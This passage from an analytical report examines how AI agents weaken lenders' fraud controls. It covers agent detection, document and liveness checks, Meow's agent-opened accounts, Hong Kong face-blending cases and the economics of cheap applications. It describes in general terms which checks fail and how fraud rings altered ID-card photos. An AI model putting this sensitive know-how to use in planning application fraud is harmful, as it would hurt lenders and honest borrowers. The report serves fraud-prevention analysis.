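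In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) studied why existing detectors miss agents. They trained four detectors to sort visitors into humans and bots, then tested them on sessions in which Anthropic's Claude operated a browser. Three of the detectors classed between 30% and 39% of the agent sessions as human, while the fourth classed them all as bots. When the researchers added "agent" as a third category, no agent sessions were classed as human, even when they replayed mouse movements recorded from real people. The detectors relied on traces of the browser-automation software, which doesn't produce the same stream of small signals as a physical mouse, and not on how the model reasons.

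Detectors that score perfectly on a controlled test may do worse in practice. In the second study, the human recordings came from people solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to screen out bots, whereas the agents were filling in forms and reading pages, so the detectors may partly have learned to tell those activities apart. Wang and colleagues warn that future agents could behave more like people. The 56 undergraduates in their study are a narrow sample of borrowers. Someone who uses a screen reader may never touch a mouse, and someone whose browser fills in saved details will hardly type.

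Behavioural checks assume that a person is paying attention to the form, which may not be true when an agent fills it in, whether the applicant is honest or not. Even a perfect agent detector would flag an honest applicant's agent as readily as a thief's, and it would pass a thief who typed everything by hand. A pause before entering the birth date also no longer suggests fraud, since an honest applicant's agent has to look the date up.

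There is less evidence on how well these systems detect fraud in lending. The Finextra piece takes its statistics from Signicat and BioCatch, which both sell fraud controls. It acknowledges that false positives can block applicants who are neurodivergent or have little credit history.

### Knowledge questions

A lender can quiz applicants about their own past. PYMNTS's *Why New Hacking Technology Has Made Application Fraud More Difficult To Fight* lists mortgage payments, licence plate numbers and salaries among the facts lenders use. A real borrower should know the answers, but a stranger would have to spend time finding them.

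A thief who has bought someone's records could have an agent search them for the answers to identity questions in seconds. A fraudster with a synthetic identity already knows the answers, because they created the history. An honest borrower, though, may not remember the monthly payment on a car loan from six years ago. If the nurse's agent answers for her, a correct answer shows only that it has access to her papers.

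PYMNTS also describes a bank account check in which the lender sends a tiny deposit and sees whether it arrives. This catches made-up account numbers, but a synthetic borrower may have a real account. The article calls both methods inefficient for online lenders that handle thousands of applications a day, and it gives no error rates for either. Knowledge questions have probably lost more of their effectiveness than any other control discussed here.

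### Document inspection

If a lender asks for a picture of a driving licence, software can check the picture for signs of forgery. The FIDO Alliance's *Document Authenticity Verification Requirements* (2026), an industry standard, defines two measures of how well the software does this. The false accept rate is the share of attempts with a fraudulent document that the software passes as genuine, and the false reject rate is the share of attempts with a genuine document that it rejects.

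The US Department of Homeland Security's 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally measured how often systems rejected genuine documents and how often they accepted fakes. The tests used identity cards from Maryland and California and fakes supplied through one of the department's investigative laboratories. Six of the seven systems missed the department's minimum standard on one or both measures, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. One system rejected only 0.6% of genuine documents but accepted 13.8% of the fakes. Another rejected more than 97% of genuine documents and still accepted over 10% of the fakes.

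The vendor Microblink reports that its system had a false accept rate of 0.88% and a false reject rate of 3.15% in the test. Microblink's *How Federal Benchmarking Exposed Real Separation in Identity Verification* adds that no other vendor stayed below the department's 10% limit on every measure, which would make its system the best of the seven.

Suppose 10,000 people apply and 100 of them send fake licences. At Microblink's rates, the system would let through about one fake and turn away about 312 honest people, so three out of four rejections would be mistakes. The system with 0.6% false rejects would turn away only 59 honest people but let through about 14 fakes. A lender that particularly wants to avoid losing customers might well choose the second system.

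The department didn't name the vendors, so a lender may not know which of the seven sets of results belongs to its own supplier. Vendors with good results are the most likely to identify themselves. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment* described the same anonymity as a possible obstacle to understanding an earlier round of tests.

Document checks assume that making a convincing fake takes skill and equipment. Image software has reduced the need for both. The Finextra piece describes online marketplaces that sell made-to-order payslips and bank statements, but it gives no independent data on them. The fakes that lenders receive may be better or worse than those in the government's test, so these error rates are only a guide.

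### Selfie and liveness checks

A selfie check compares the applicant's face with the photo on the identity document. A liveness check tests whether a real person, rather than a picture or generated video, is in front of the camera. The government's Rally tested the two checks separately.

Face matching did better than document inspection. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* describes a test of 16 systems with 1,632 volunteers. Ten systems met all the minimum standards and five met the stricter goals, but three failed to match genuine people to their own documents more than half the time. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reported that the median system's false match rate was 11 times higher when the impostor belonged to the same demographic group as the real owner.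 Only seven of the 16 systems kept that rate to an acceptable level. A thief with thousands of stolen identities is likely to hold some that are a fairly close match to the thief.

Complete identity verification products also vary in accuracy. In *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (2024), Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues tested five products on nearly 4,000 volunteers for the General Services Administration, a federal agency. One product rejected about 53% of genuine people, give or take 8 percentage points, according to Biometric Update's *GSA equity test shows selfie biometrics effective*. Two treated demographic groups equally, and two performed poorly for at least one group. One of those two rejected Black participants more often, according to Nextgov's *GSA testing finds variations in the accuracy of digital ID verification tech*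 (2024). The study doesn't name the vendors, but a government privacy document for it lists TransUnion, Socure and LexisNexis among the suppliers, so these are probably the kind of products lenders buy.

Active liveness checks require the user to do something, while passive ones only analyse the image. Only one of the 12 passive systems in the Rally met the minimum standard for stopping attacks, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*. That system, from Paravision, let through 1.7% of attacks, rejected fewer than 0.5% of real users and took 2.3 seconds. Three of the six active systems met the standard. One stopped every attack but rejected about 6% of real users. Another, from Idemia, let through 3.3% of attacks, rejected 4.8% of real users and took 23 seconds.

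All of those attacks showed something false to the camera. The US standards agency NIST (2023) had earlier tested passive software against the same type of attack. A fraudster might instead feed generated video into the application in place of the camera's picture, and these tests don't measure how often that would work.

A living face that matches the document is hard to obtain, and automating the forms doesn't supply one, so a good liveness check still forces a fraudster to spend effort or money on each identity. The honest nurse can complete it in less than half a minute. She has to pick up the phone herself, so she at least learns that her agent is applying for something, but the check can't show that she agreed to the terms. It also doesn't stop a borrower who uses her own face and never intends to repay, and one accomplice could pose as many invented people unless the lender compares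 faces across applications.

### Manual review

When the automated checks disagree, a lender can pass the application to an employee, who might phone the applicant or ask for more documents. The Finextra piece describes people whom software handles badly, such as refugees without formal identity papers and freelancers whose network addresses change. A human reviewer can accept an explanation that the software's rules don't cover.

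Here the lender's own time is the limit, so the system works only if suspicious applications are rare. If a lender with Upstart's roughly 23,000 requests a day flagged 1% and spent ten minutes on each flagged request, it would need about 38 hours of work a day, or five full-time reviewers. With ten times as many applications, it would need fifty reviewers, unless it loosened its rules or refused flagged applicants without reviewing them.

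Errors in the other controls add to the reviewers' workload. If the same lender inspected everyone's documents, a false reject rate of 3.15% would send more than 700 honest people a day to manual review. AI can help staff clear the queue faster, but a phone call still takes staff time. Independent tests of document and face systems don't cover the staff who handle rejected cases, so there is no comparable error rate for manual review.

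### What each control assumes

| Control | What it assumes | Remaining strength | Evidence on errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching details to records | A consistent history is hard to build | Good against careless inventions, weak against an identity built up over years | No independent rates |
| Velocity checks | Applicants are in a hurry and reuse phones or devices | Moderate against rings that reuse details, weak against software that can wait | Vendor figures only |
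| Device and network fingerprints | Devices are costly, and software looks different from a person's browser | Moderate for linking applications, weak for spotting agents | Independent test of agents: Cloudflare caught one of seven |
| Behavioural biometrics | A person is paying attention to the form | Strong for now at spotting agents, but can't tell honest ones from dishonest ones | Independent tests of agents; mostly vendor figures for fraud |
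| Knowledge questions | Only the borrower knows the history | Weak | No independent rates |
| Document inspection | Convincing fakes take skill and equipment | Strong in the best product, poor in most | Government test: fakes accepted ranged from 0.88% to at least 13.8% |
| Selfie and liveness checks | Each applicant needs a matching, living face | Strong against stolen identities in the best products, none against borrowers who plan to default | Government tests, which didn't cover video fed in place of the camera's picture |
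| Manual review | Suspicious applications are few enough for staff to read | Good for unusual cases, but limited by staff time | No independent rates |

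## What can AI agents already do in a financial application?

How far these checks have already weakened depends on how much of an application AI can handle today. Companies that sell agent services describe what their products do, but have a reason to exaggerate. Police and banks report actual frauds, but only the ones they discovered. Consultants and fraud-control vendors also publish predictions, often in the present tense, so readers can easily mistake them for reports of events.

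### A business bank account opened by an agent

In April 2026 the New York financial technology company Meow announced a service that lets AI agents open and manage US business bank accounts. The user pastes a prompt into an assistant such as Claude or ChatGPT, telling it to read Meow's instructions and set up an account. Grasshopper Bank provides the banking, since Meow is not a bank itself.

Meow's descriptions differ on how much the agent does. According to the press release, a user could "initiate" an account with a prompt. The next day, Crawford (2026), in *AI Agents Can Now Open and Run Your Business Bank Account*, a post on Meow's website, listed "complete KYC" among the jobs an agent could do from end to end. Taken literally, this would mean that the agent proves its user's identity to a bank.

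Two months later, Meow's chief executive described the process in more detail in *The One-Prompt Business* (Arvanaghi, 2026), calling the identity check "the intentional human step". The agent connects to Meow's server, signs up with the user's email address and retrieves the passcode that Meow emails. It then sends the user a link to Plaid, a company that verifies identities. The user spends three to five minutes entering a Social Security number, photographing a driving licence and taking a selfie. If the user passes, the agent receives a digital key that lets it read the account and ask to make payments. The user decides whether to switch on bank transfers and card spending, and sets the limits.

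An agent that "completes KYC" starts the identity check, waits for a person to do it, and then continues. Meow's *Agent-Native vs. Agent-Compatible* likewise lists three steps in opening an account, one of which a human does.

*Founder Identity Verification* (Crawford, 2026) describes a design in which the agent doesn't see the identity evidence. The agent receives only a reference code, the time and whether the user passed, while the bank runs its own checks under the CIP Rule. Crawford gives two reasons. The bank has to verify customers in a system that it controls or has contracted for, and a chatbot conversation is a bad place to keep a Social Security number because copies may survive in logs.

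According to the same post, Meow also reuses a successful identity check, which matters more for fraud. A person who opens accounts for more companies doesn't have to show a licence or take a selfie again. The first account takes a few minutes of human attention, and later ones may take almost none. But all of them are tied to one verified person, so Meow and the bank can see the connection. A fraudster who wanted accounts that looked unrelated would still need a new identity and a matching face for each.

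Meow is also inconsistent about whether an agent can move money without a person's approval. The press release said that agents could send payments "autonomously", but Crawford's launch post said that by default they could not move money on their own. Arvanaghi's June post said in one place that a person must approve every payment, and in another that only payments above a limit set by the user need approval. A help page from Meow (2026) adds that an agent can't bypass a rule requiring a second person's approval.

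All of this comes from the seller, and none of the posts includes the number of accounts agents have opened or the share of attempts that failed. The service also isn't a form of borrowing, and Meow issues its corporate cards without a credit check, so nobody has to decide whether the customer will repay a loan.

### Forming the company as well

Meow extended the service in May. Arvanaghi (2026) announced in *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company and Open Your Business Bank* that an agent could form a company in any US state and open a bank account for it in the same conversation. A user with several agents could give each one its own company, account and card.

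Twelve days later, in a June post, Arvanaghi wrote that fully automated company formation "doesn't exist yet" and told users to file through the websites of Stripe Atlas or Clerky, two formation services whose forms a person still had to fill in. The agent could compare types of company, prepare the answers and watch for the confirmation email. Arvanaghi estimated that this was roughly 80% of the mental work and said that agent-driven formation was on Meow's roadmap.

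The May announcement may have described a feature that only some users had, or it may have used the word "form" loosely, as the launch post did with "complete". The feature seems to have existed by July. Crawford described forming a Delaware company inside Claude, which asked four questions before passing the identity check to Plaid.

An agent still has to wait for the government to issue a new company's federal tax number, which the company needs before it can open a bank account. In June, Arvanaghi expected this to take one or two weeks. The bank must also identify the person behind the company, but Crawford wrote that a passport and an address check were usually enough for founders abroad who have no US tax number.

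A new company with a bank account can't borrow much, because it has no revenue or credit history, but it is still useful to a fraudster. The New Jersey ring, for example, had to keep replacing its sham companies. Software that prepares the paperwork would make each replacement easier, although Meow's process would tie every company to someone who had shown their face.

### Personal loans and ordinary credit cards

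Meow's service is for business accounts, so it is not evidence of whether an assistant can complete an application for a personal loan or a consumer credit card. Arvanaghi claimed in June that three rivals in business banking, Mercury, Brex and Rho, offered no way for an agent to open an account without a person using their websites. That claim comes from a competitor and also covers only business accounts.

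A borrower doesn't need a special service, however, because a general-purpose agent can use the lender's public form. Filling in a long form is no longer hard for these agents. In the study by Wang and colleagues, agents booked flights through a form with several steps. Meow's sign-up involves more varied work, since the agent has to read technical instructions, fetch a code from an email and configure the account it has opened.

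Filling in a loan form takes the same sort of work. But Wang and colleagues measured how easily a website could recognise agents, not how often agents gave a lender correct answers. An agent that finishes the form could still enter take-home pay where the lender wanted income before tax.

The agent is most likely to get stuck on steps that require something outside the browser, such as a code texted to the nurse's phone or a selfie. She can complete either in a minute, but a thief with an equally good agent wouldn't have her phone or her face.

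### AI-made documents in Australian home loans

Australian banks spent much of 2026 investigating mortgage fraud, and the evidence from there mostly concerns forged paperwork.

OurTop10, a research platform, surveyed 1,018 Australian borrowers online. According to Information Age's *1 in 5 borrowers use AI to fake mortgage documents* (2026), 18% said they had used AI to alter or create a document for a mortgage application. Bank statements were the most common type. Employment documents came to 9%, and payslips or other proof of income to 6%. A few borrowers had made documents showing competing lenders' interest rates, which would help in bargaining.

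The word "fake" in that headline overstates the survey's findings, because the survey did not separate truthful documents from false ones. Someone could have answered yes after asking a chatbot to tidy up a letter about their job or after using one to add $30,000 to a payslip. The headline of Martin (2026), *Nearly one in five Australians say they used AI on loan documents*, is more accurate. Information Age paraphrases the question instead of quoting it, so it is hard to know how respondents understood it. Some respondents who had committed fraud presumably would not admit it.

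The survey's results by age also suggest that the share of people applying now who use AI in this way could be well above 18%. Among Gen Z borrowers, whom the survey defined as 14 to 29, 56% said they had done so, as did 36% of those aged 30 to 45. Since the overall figure was only 18%, people under 46 can have made up no more than half of the sample. Many of the older borrowers probably took out their mortgages before these tools existed. But the 56% may rest on few answers. If a tenth of the sample belonged to Gen Z, that would be about 100 people.

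Richard Atkinson, who runs fraud and identity for the credit bureau Experian in Australia and New Zealand, thinks human reviewers can barely spot these documents any more. *Experian's fraud chief says AI documents 'near impossible' to detect* (Tchetchenian, 2026) quotes him as seeing a "really tight correlation" between better forgeries and the release of Google's Nano Banana Pro image model in November 2025. Experian sells fraud checks, and a correlation in its own caseload doesn't prove the model produced the forgeries. But the explanation is plausible. Karin Verspoor, a computing dean at RMIT University, told Information Age that altering a PDF convincingly used to take specialist software or design skills.

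People appear throughout the bank investigations. Brownlee (2026) reported in *NAB investigation reveals involvement of accountants in major loan fraud* that National Australia Bank (NAB) referred several parties to the authorities in June over an alleged loan fraud syndicate. In August AUSTRAC, Australia's financial crime agency, announced the results of an operation that analysed data from ten major banks. Martin (2026), in *AUSTRAC uncovers coordinated mortgage fraud, FBAA calls for industry unity*, put the suspect loans at hundreds of millions of dollars. AUSTRAC referred mortgage brokers, accountants and lawyers to other authorities.

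Bank executives then argued about who was to blame. ANZ's chief executive, Nuno Matos, told a parliamentary hearing that most of the mortgage fraud in the bank's review had come through brokers (Tchetchenian, 2026, *Matos claims ‘majority’ of mortgage fraud stems from broker channel*). The head of Commonwealth Bank responded that technology and some groups of customers were also part of the problem (Ell, 2026, *CBA CEO pushes back on broker blame in mortgage fraud debate*).

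A broker gathers a home buyer's papers and sends them to a lender, much as an AI agent might do for the nurse. But in these cases a dishonest broker or accountant could also vouch for the documents, and software has no professional standing that would make a false payslip more credible. AI may have made the forgeries cheaper and better, but the schemes still relied on people the banks trusted.

AUSTRAC's figure covers suspected mortgage fraud in general, and how much of that money involved AI is unknown. EY's *Five questions for bank boards to ask about lending fraud* says that recent revelations suggest "AI-powered home loan fraud is a multi-billion-dollar problem". It shows no calculation, and EY is a consulting firm that sells advice to banks on this subject.

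### Altered faces in Hong Kong

Hong Kong police alleged, at the time of the arrests, that four groups had used AI on the face or the identity card in an application. "Stooges" are people who let a gang use their face or bank account.

| When | Applications | Result | What AI did | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 to July 2023 | Up to 90 for loans | Four loans, HK$200,000 in all | Swapped faces during online face checks | Stole identity cards, forged papers, applied |
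| Arrests in April 2025 | 44 for bank accounts | 30 accounts | Merged a scammer's face with the cardholder's | Took the selfies, borrowed, laundered money |
| September 2024 to the following April | Not stated | Accounts, and applications for loans and cards | Merged faces in the same way | Ran 18 stooge accounts |
| Arrests reported in September 2026 | 210 suspicious ones | HK$1.13 million laundered | Helped put stooges' photos on stolen cards and vary their looks | Supplied faces, ran the scheme |

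Face-swapping hardly worked in a 2023 loan fraud in Hong Kong. RTHK (2023), the city's public broadcaster, reported that this was the first time police had caught fraudsters using it to take out loans. The group used it in at least 20 loan applications, according to the *South China Morning Post* (SCMP). The Standard's *Six arrested for defrauding HK200000 using deepfake face swap program* reports that it fooled the face check once, so at least three of the group's four loans seem to have been obtained without it. The six people raised about US$26,000 in total over most of a year.

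The group arrested in April 2025 altered the identity card instead of the live picture. According to SCMP's *8 arrested over running Hong Kong scam ring, opening bank accounts* (2025), its members used AI to blend a scammer's features into the photo on a lost card, and the scammer then uploaded an ordinary selfie. A liveness check would have detected a real person in front of the camera, and the face would have matched the card.

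This worked in 30 of 44 attempts, or 68%. The group then used the accounts for loans and card purchases worth HK$860,000 (about US$110,000). AI produced the image in only 15 of the successful attempts. In the other 15, the group replaced the photo on the card with the scammer's own, which people could do long before generative AI. Police didn't say how many failed attempts used each method, so we can't tell whether blending the faces improved the odds. Experts cited in Ma's *Hong Kong banks urged to use government platform to combat deepfake applications* thought the banks were vulnerable because they relied on photos and couldn't verify applicants' data.

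SCMP's *Hong Kong loan scammers using AI to alter identity card photos* reports that another investigation found the same technique in a larger operation, with 22 arrests and more than HK$190 million laundered. That amount is the money moved through the accounts, not lenders' losses. The group could use AI to alter the photos, but it still needed many people to receive the money. Fifteen of those arrested were stooge account holders, two were alleged masterminds and five were core members.

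The 2026 case comes closest to removing the need for a separate face for each applicant. 香港中通社's *警方全港性執法打擊詐騙等罪行 拘269人涉款3.2億* (2026), a Chinese-language agency report, describes ringleaders who used photo-editing software and AI tools to put stooges' pictures on stolen identity cards, changing details such as hairstyles and glasses so that the pictures would pass for different applicants. *犯罪集團用假身份證頭像開戶洗黑錢 警拘15人* (陳, 2026) reports that police arrested 15 people and found 210 suspicious applications at three banks and a payment company. The money laundered comes to about US$690 per application. Neither report mentions loans, but a lender that uses the same kind of check would face the same trick. Comparing each new face with those of earlier applicants might catch it, if the software can match faces despite such changes.

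### Has an agent run a fraud from start to finish?

The police and bank reports on the Australian and Hong Kong cases don't describe an agent that chose the lenders, submitted the forms and responded when a lender asked for more information. People used AI to make a document or change a face, but they obtained the identity cards, arranged the accounts and collected the money themselves.

This is only weak evidence that no such fraud has happened. Lenders often can't tell when software has filled in a form, and they may record the unpaid loan as ordinary bad debt. Police also find large groups more easily than small ones, and a fraudster who replaced five helpers with an agent would have five fewer people who could be arrested or talk. Firm proof that an agent sent the applications would probably have to come from a seized computer or the agent company's logs.

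General agents can already fill in application forms, image models can produce fake payslips, and altered identity cards have passed real banks' checks. Someone could combine these without any further advance in AI, so it is reasonable to expect an agent that handles most of an application fraud. It would still need stolen or invented identities and somewhere to send the money.

Several industry warnings describe that combination as if it were already common. FedPayments Improvement's *What Is Real?*, part of the Federal Reserve's guidance on synthetic identities, says that generative AI lets criminals automate inventing a person, completing the application, passing the face check and making the later transactions. It calls this "not a distant or hypothetical threat", but names no case in which software did all four. Most of the list is believable as a description of what the tools could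 do, but the paper gives no figure for how much fraud agents now commit.

PYMNTS's *AI Fraudsters Are Building the Perfect Fake Borrower* (2026) similarly describes synthetic borrowers with deepfake video, cloned voices and invented careers designed to satisfy a lender's models. Its warning that these borrowers could distort credit models and overwhelm fraud systems is a forecast. Meow's chief executive also predicts that banking "will rapidly shift away from apps and dashboards" towards agents, but the company would profit from that change.

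## How does fraud change when an application costs almost nothing?

An application is worth sending to a lender if it is likely to bring the fraudster more than it costs. If agents make applications much cheaper, some that would have lost money become worth sending. A simple model shows how large this effect could be and why it is probably smaller than the fall in labour costs suggests.

### The break-even chance

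Let p be the chance that a lender funds a fraudulent application, V the fraudster's net proceeds if it does, and c the cost of the attempt. On average, the attempt pays when

pV > c

or, put another way, when p is greater than c/V. Suppose V is $5,000 and c is $50, mostly for the time someone spends gathering details and filling in the form. The break-even chance is then 1%, so a fraudster who sends 100 applications needs one loan to cover the costs. If an agent cuts c to $1, the break-even chance falls to 0.02%, or one loan in 5,000 applications. All these inputs are illustrative, as are those in the worked examples that follow.

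*Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) derives the same condition for online attacks in general. If 1% of targets will yield money, attacking everyone pays only if the net gain from a success is more than 99 times the cost of an attempt. When attempts cost almost nothing, as with spam email, the attacker has little reason to be selective. A loan fraudster who pays $50 per attempt would concentrate on the lenders with the weakest checks, but one who pays $1 would try nearly all of them.

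According to *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026), attacks become unprofitable once the chance of blocking them exceeds 1 − c/V, where c is the cost of an attempt and V is the gain from a successful one. If a successful fraud yields $5,000, a lender has to stop more than 99% of fraudulent applications to make them unprofitable when each attempt costs $50, and more than 99.98% when each costs $1.

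The formula leaves out how many applications a person has time to send. If a lender funds 5% of a fraudster's applications, each one brings in $250 on average, so cutting the cost of an application from $50 to $1 raises the profit per attempt only from $200 to $249. But someone who needs an hour for each form can send about 40 a week, while software could send that many in minutes. An agent therefore helps a fraudster mainly by increasing volume when a lender's checks are weak, and by making applications profitable even when very few are funded if the checks are strong.

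### What more fraud does to the review queue

Suppose a lender receives 99,000 honest applications and 1,000 fraudulent ones in a month. Its automated check catches 95% of the fraudulent applications and wrongly flags 2% of the honest ones. The table shows what happens if fraudulent applications rise to 10,000 and nothing else changes.

| | 1,000 fraudulent applications | 10,000 fraudulent applications |
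|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent applications flagged | 950 | 9,500 |
| Honest applications flagged | 1,980 | 1,980 |
| Total flagged | 2,930 | 11,480 |
| Fraudulent applications missed | 50 | 500 |
| Staff time at ten minutes per flag | 488 hours | 1,913 hours |

The starting share of 1% is realistic. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) found that about 1% of more than 500,000 online account applications to a large retail bank were fraudulent. A surge to 10,000 is also realistic. SentiLink reported that a bot attack in the second half of 2025 sent one car lender more than 10,000 fraudulent applications a day. It also reported that identity theft briefly reached nearly 35% of applications at one major lender. SentiLink didn't say whether the bot used AI, and much simpler software can also submit forms.

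As fraud rises in the example, the share of flagged applications that are fraudulent grows from 32% to 83%. The flags are more accurate, but honest applicants are worse off. If the lender has only enough staff for the original 2,930 reviews and picks cases at random, about 505 of the 1,980 honest applicants flagged will get a review. The other 1,475 will have to wait, or the lender will refuse them.

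Loosening the check could shorten the queue, but even if the lender never flagged another honest person, 2,930 reviews would leave at least 7,070 fraudulent applications unexamined. The lender could instead refuse everyone it flags. Before the surge, this would have turned away about two honest people for every fraudster. Now it turns away one honest person for every five fraudsters, so automatic refusal looks much more attractive to the lender.

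More fraud also changes how a lender should treat doubtful cases. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) weighs the cost of refusing an honest applicant against the cost of accepting a fraudulent one. If these costs are $250 and $5,000, the lender does best to refuse anyone whose chance of being a fraudster is above 250/5,250, or about 4.8%. An applicant whose details are equally common among honest people and fraudsters had a 1% chance of being a fraudster before the surge. After it, the same application carries a 9.2% chance, so the lender now refuses her.

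The $250 covers only the lender's lost business. *FiFAR* (2023) points out that the refused applicant may be left without a bank account or credit. Fraud models trained on that study's data also tended to raise more false alarms about people aged 50 or over. According to *Prisoners of Their Own Devices*, banks usually require that a model wrongly flag no more than 5% of honest applicants, because those customers may leave.

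Honest people's agents could overload the queue even if fraud didn't increase. If honest borrowers tripled their applications because applying had become easy, the same check would flag 5,940 honest applications instead of 1,980. With the original 950 fraudulent ones, the total would be 6,890, more than twice what the staff can handle.

A lender would notice the longer queue immediately but might not notice the extra fraud it had missed. Custer (2026) explains in *What Happened to Identity Fraud Rates in 2H 2025?* that charge-offs often come months or years after an application, and that fraud is confirmed even later, if at all.

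### What stays expensive

A fraudulent application also requires things other than labour, such as stolen details, a phone number and a share of a bank account. Suppose these cost $30 per attempt, on top of the $50 of labour. Cutting the labour cost by 98%, to $1, then reduces the total by only 61%, from $80 to $31. The break-even chance falls from 1.6% to 0.62%.

Stolen personal details are unlikely to be the main constraint on fraud. In *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) cited an offer of bank login details with a face value of $10 million for $500. They argued that the hard part was getting the money out, because a thief usually needed a mule, someone who receives stolen money and passes it on. They quoted an estimate that there were up to 10,000 stolen logins for every available mule.

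That evidence is old and concerns thieves who emptied existing accounts, where the bank could often reverse the transfer. Loan fraudsters still need an account that the lender will pay into and that no bank will freeze before they withdraw the money. But opening one under a false name has probably become easier since 2011, when Florêncio and Herley wrote that it required a visit to a branch. Fraudsters are trying to open such accounts. In late 2025, SentiLink's mean identity theft rate was above 10% for applications to open everyday bank accounts, compared with 0.75% for consumer loans other than credit cards and car loans. Some of those accounts were presumably meant for fraud other than loan fraud.

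Phone numbers also have a market price. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* reports that passing a text-message check cost an average of $0.26 in the United States and $4.93 in Japan over the year to July 2025. The researchers attribute high prices in some countries to SIM card costs and photo ID rules. These prices are for accounts on social media and other websites, and lenders may be harder to fool. Still, they show how a small charge can matter when an attempt otherwise costs little. An extra $4.93 raises the cost of a $50 attempt by about a tenth but makes a $1 attempt almost six times as expensive.

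Convincing devices cost more. PPC Land reported that the security company HUMAN had found 25 virtual phones, with supporting fraud services, for rent at $2,970 a month, or about $119 per phone.

Fraudsters also risk arrest. If q is the chance that an attempt leads to arrest and L is what the fraudster would pay to avoid the punishment, an attempt pays only when

pV > c + qL

If L is $500,000 and q is one in 10,000, the risk adds $50 to the cost of each attempt, enough to cancel out the saving on labour. But q may be far lower, since Florêncio and Herley described prosecution as extremely rare. In the speech *Deepfakes and the AI Arms Race in Bank Cybersecurity*, Federal Reserve governor Barr (2025) called for heavier penalties for AI-assisted fraud and more spending on enforcement. The spending probably matters more, because a heavy penalty adds little to the expected cost if hardly anyone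 is caught.

The main limit on fraud with stolen identities is therefore likely to be the supply of accounts that can receive the money, like those the Hong Kong stooges provided. If cheap applications attract more fraudsters, competition for these accounts would raise their price and offset some of the fraudsters' savings on labour.

A borrower who stacks loans under his own name and never means to repay already has an identity, a credit history and a bank account. His main obstacles are the tedium of applying and not knowing which lenders to try, and an agent could remove both. But the defaults will be on his own credit file, so he can't easily do it again. Easier applications may therefore increase first-party fraud by tempting more people to try it once.

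### Synthetic identities still take months

A fraudster who uses a synthetic identity also needs a credit history, and extra labour does little to build one faster. Many US lenders use FICO scores, which require at least one account that has been open for six months, according to myFICO's *What are the minimum requirements for a FICO® Score?* Equifax Canada's *The Invisible Threat* (2026) still describes synthetic identity fraud as a "long con".

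Agents can manage many fake identities at once. If each one takes an hour of work a month, a full-time worker can manage about 160, while agents could make small purchases and pay bills for thousands. FedPayments Improvement warns that AI tools can also adjust the timing, amounts and merchants to avoid triggering fraud alerts. But if a fraudster opened the first accounts for 1,000 new identities in January, none would normally have a credit score before July.

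The fraudster also has to put up money during the wait. If each identity has $300 in unpaid purchases at any time, maintaining 7,000 of them, the number the New Jersey ring created, would tie up $2.1 million.

Piggybacking can shorten the wait. Agents could arrange it more quickly, but they can't create more old accounts or make the owners willing to rent them out.

Because of the delay, current losses are a poor guide to how many synthetic identities fraudsters are now preparing. A large batch begun in late 2026 might not bust out until 2028.

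### What the figures show so far

Fraud rates have not risen nearly as fast as the cost of labour fell in the model. SentiLink's *What 170M+ Applications Tell Us About Fraud in 2026* (2026) found that identity theft, first-party fraud and synthetic fraud all declined as a share of applications during the first half of the year. Identity theft was still higher over the whole half-year than in any of the company's earlier reports, and SentiLink doubted that the decline would last. Synthetic fraud stayed within its usual range of 0.5% to 0.9%. Because these figures are shares, the number of fraudulent applications could have grown while the rate fell, if honest people also applied more often.

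In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) used a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels to look for changes among criminals. They found that AI had mostly helped people running schemes that were already highly automated, such as social media bots and some romance scams, and had not caused widespread disruption. They identify administration and "cashing out" (turning the proceeds into usable money) as important barriers to growth, which fits the idea that labour is only one of several limits. But they studied forums, not organised crime groups, so their data could miss a well-run loan fraud ring. AI agents have also improved since the paper was published in March.

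### Lenders' costs fall too

AI can make applications cheaper to check as well as to send. If software gathered the records for each flagged case and cut the review from ten minutes to two, staff could get through all 11,480 flags in 383 hours, less than the 488 hours they needed before the surge.

Faster reviews don't find the fraud that the automated check missed. To bring those 500 cases back down to 50, the lender would have to catch 99.5% of fraud instead of 95%, without flagging more honest people.

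Barr expects defenders to improve more slowly than attackers, because a bank has to test a new control thoroughly and a single failure can be very costly, while a fraudster can fail repeatedly at little expense. He later told a conference on community banking that fraud-detection tools had become cheaper as more companies sold them, according to Banking Dive. Small banks may not benefit as quickly, because they depend on outside companies for their main computer systems. In American Banker's *Fed's Barr*, the governor said there was "a very long way to go" in making cyber defences affordable for them.

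Better defences also give fraudsters more reason to invest in getting round them. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) models an attacker who can use AI to weaken a defender's AI. The attacker's return on AI rises with the defender's investment, because there is more to weaken. The defender may still benefit from investing, but less than if the attacker didn't respond. SentiLink saw something similar in early 2026, when identity thieves sent applications through home internet connections that major commercial detection lists had not identified. They also used victims' abandoned phone numbers and email addresses, which made the applications look more genuine.

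### Is effort a good way to screen people?

In the standard economic theory, which Michael Spence published in 1973, an action that requires effort reveals something about the person who does it if it is easier for the people the observer wants to find. Writing a good application, for example, may be easier for a strong job candidate than for a weak one.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied how AI writing tools changed the value of tailored applications on Freelancer.com, where people bid for short coding jobs. Before the tools, a noticeably better-tailored application improved a worker's chances as much as cutting the bid by $26. Afterwards, employers valued tailoring much less, and it no longer predicted who would complete the job. In a simulated market where written applications carried no information, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often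 and the least able fifth 14% more often.

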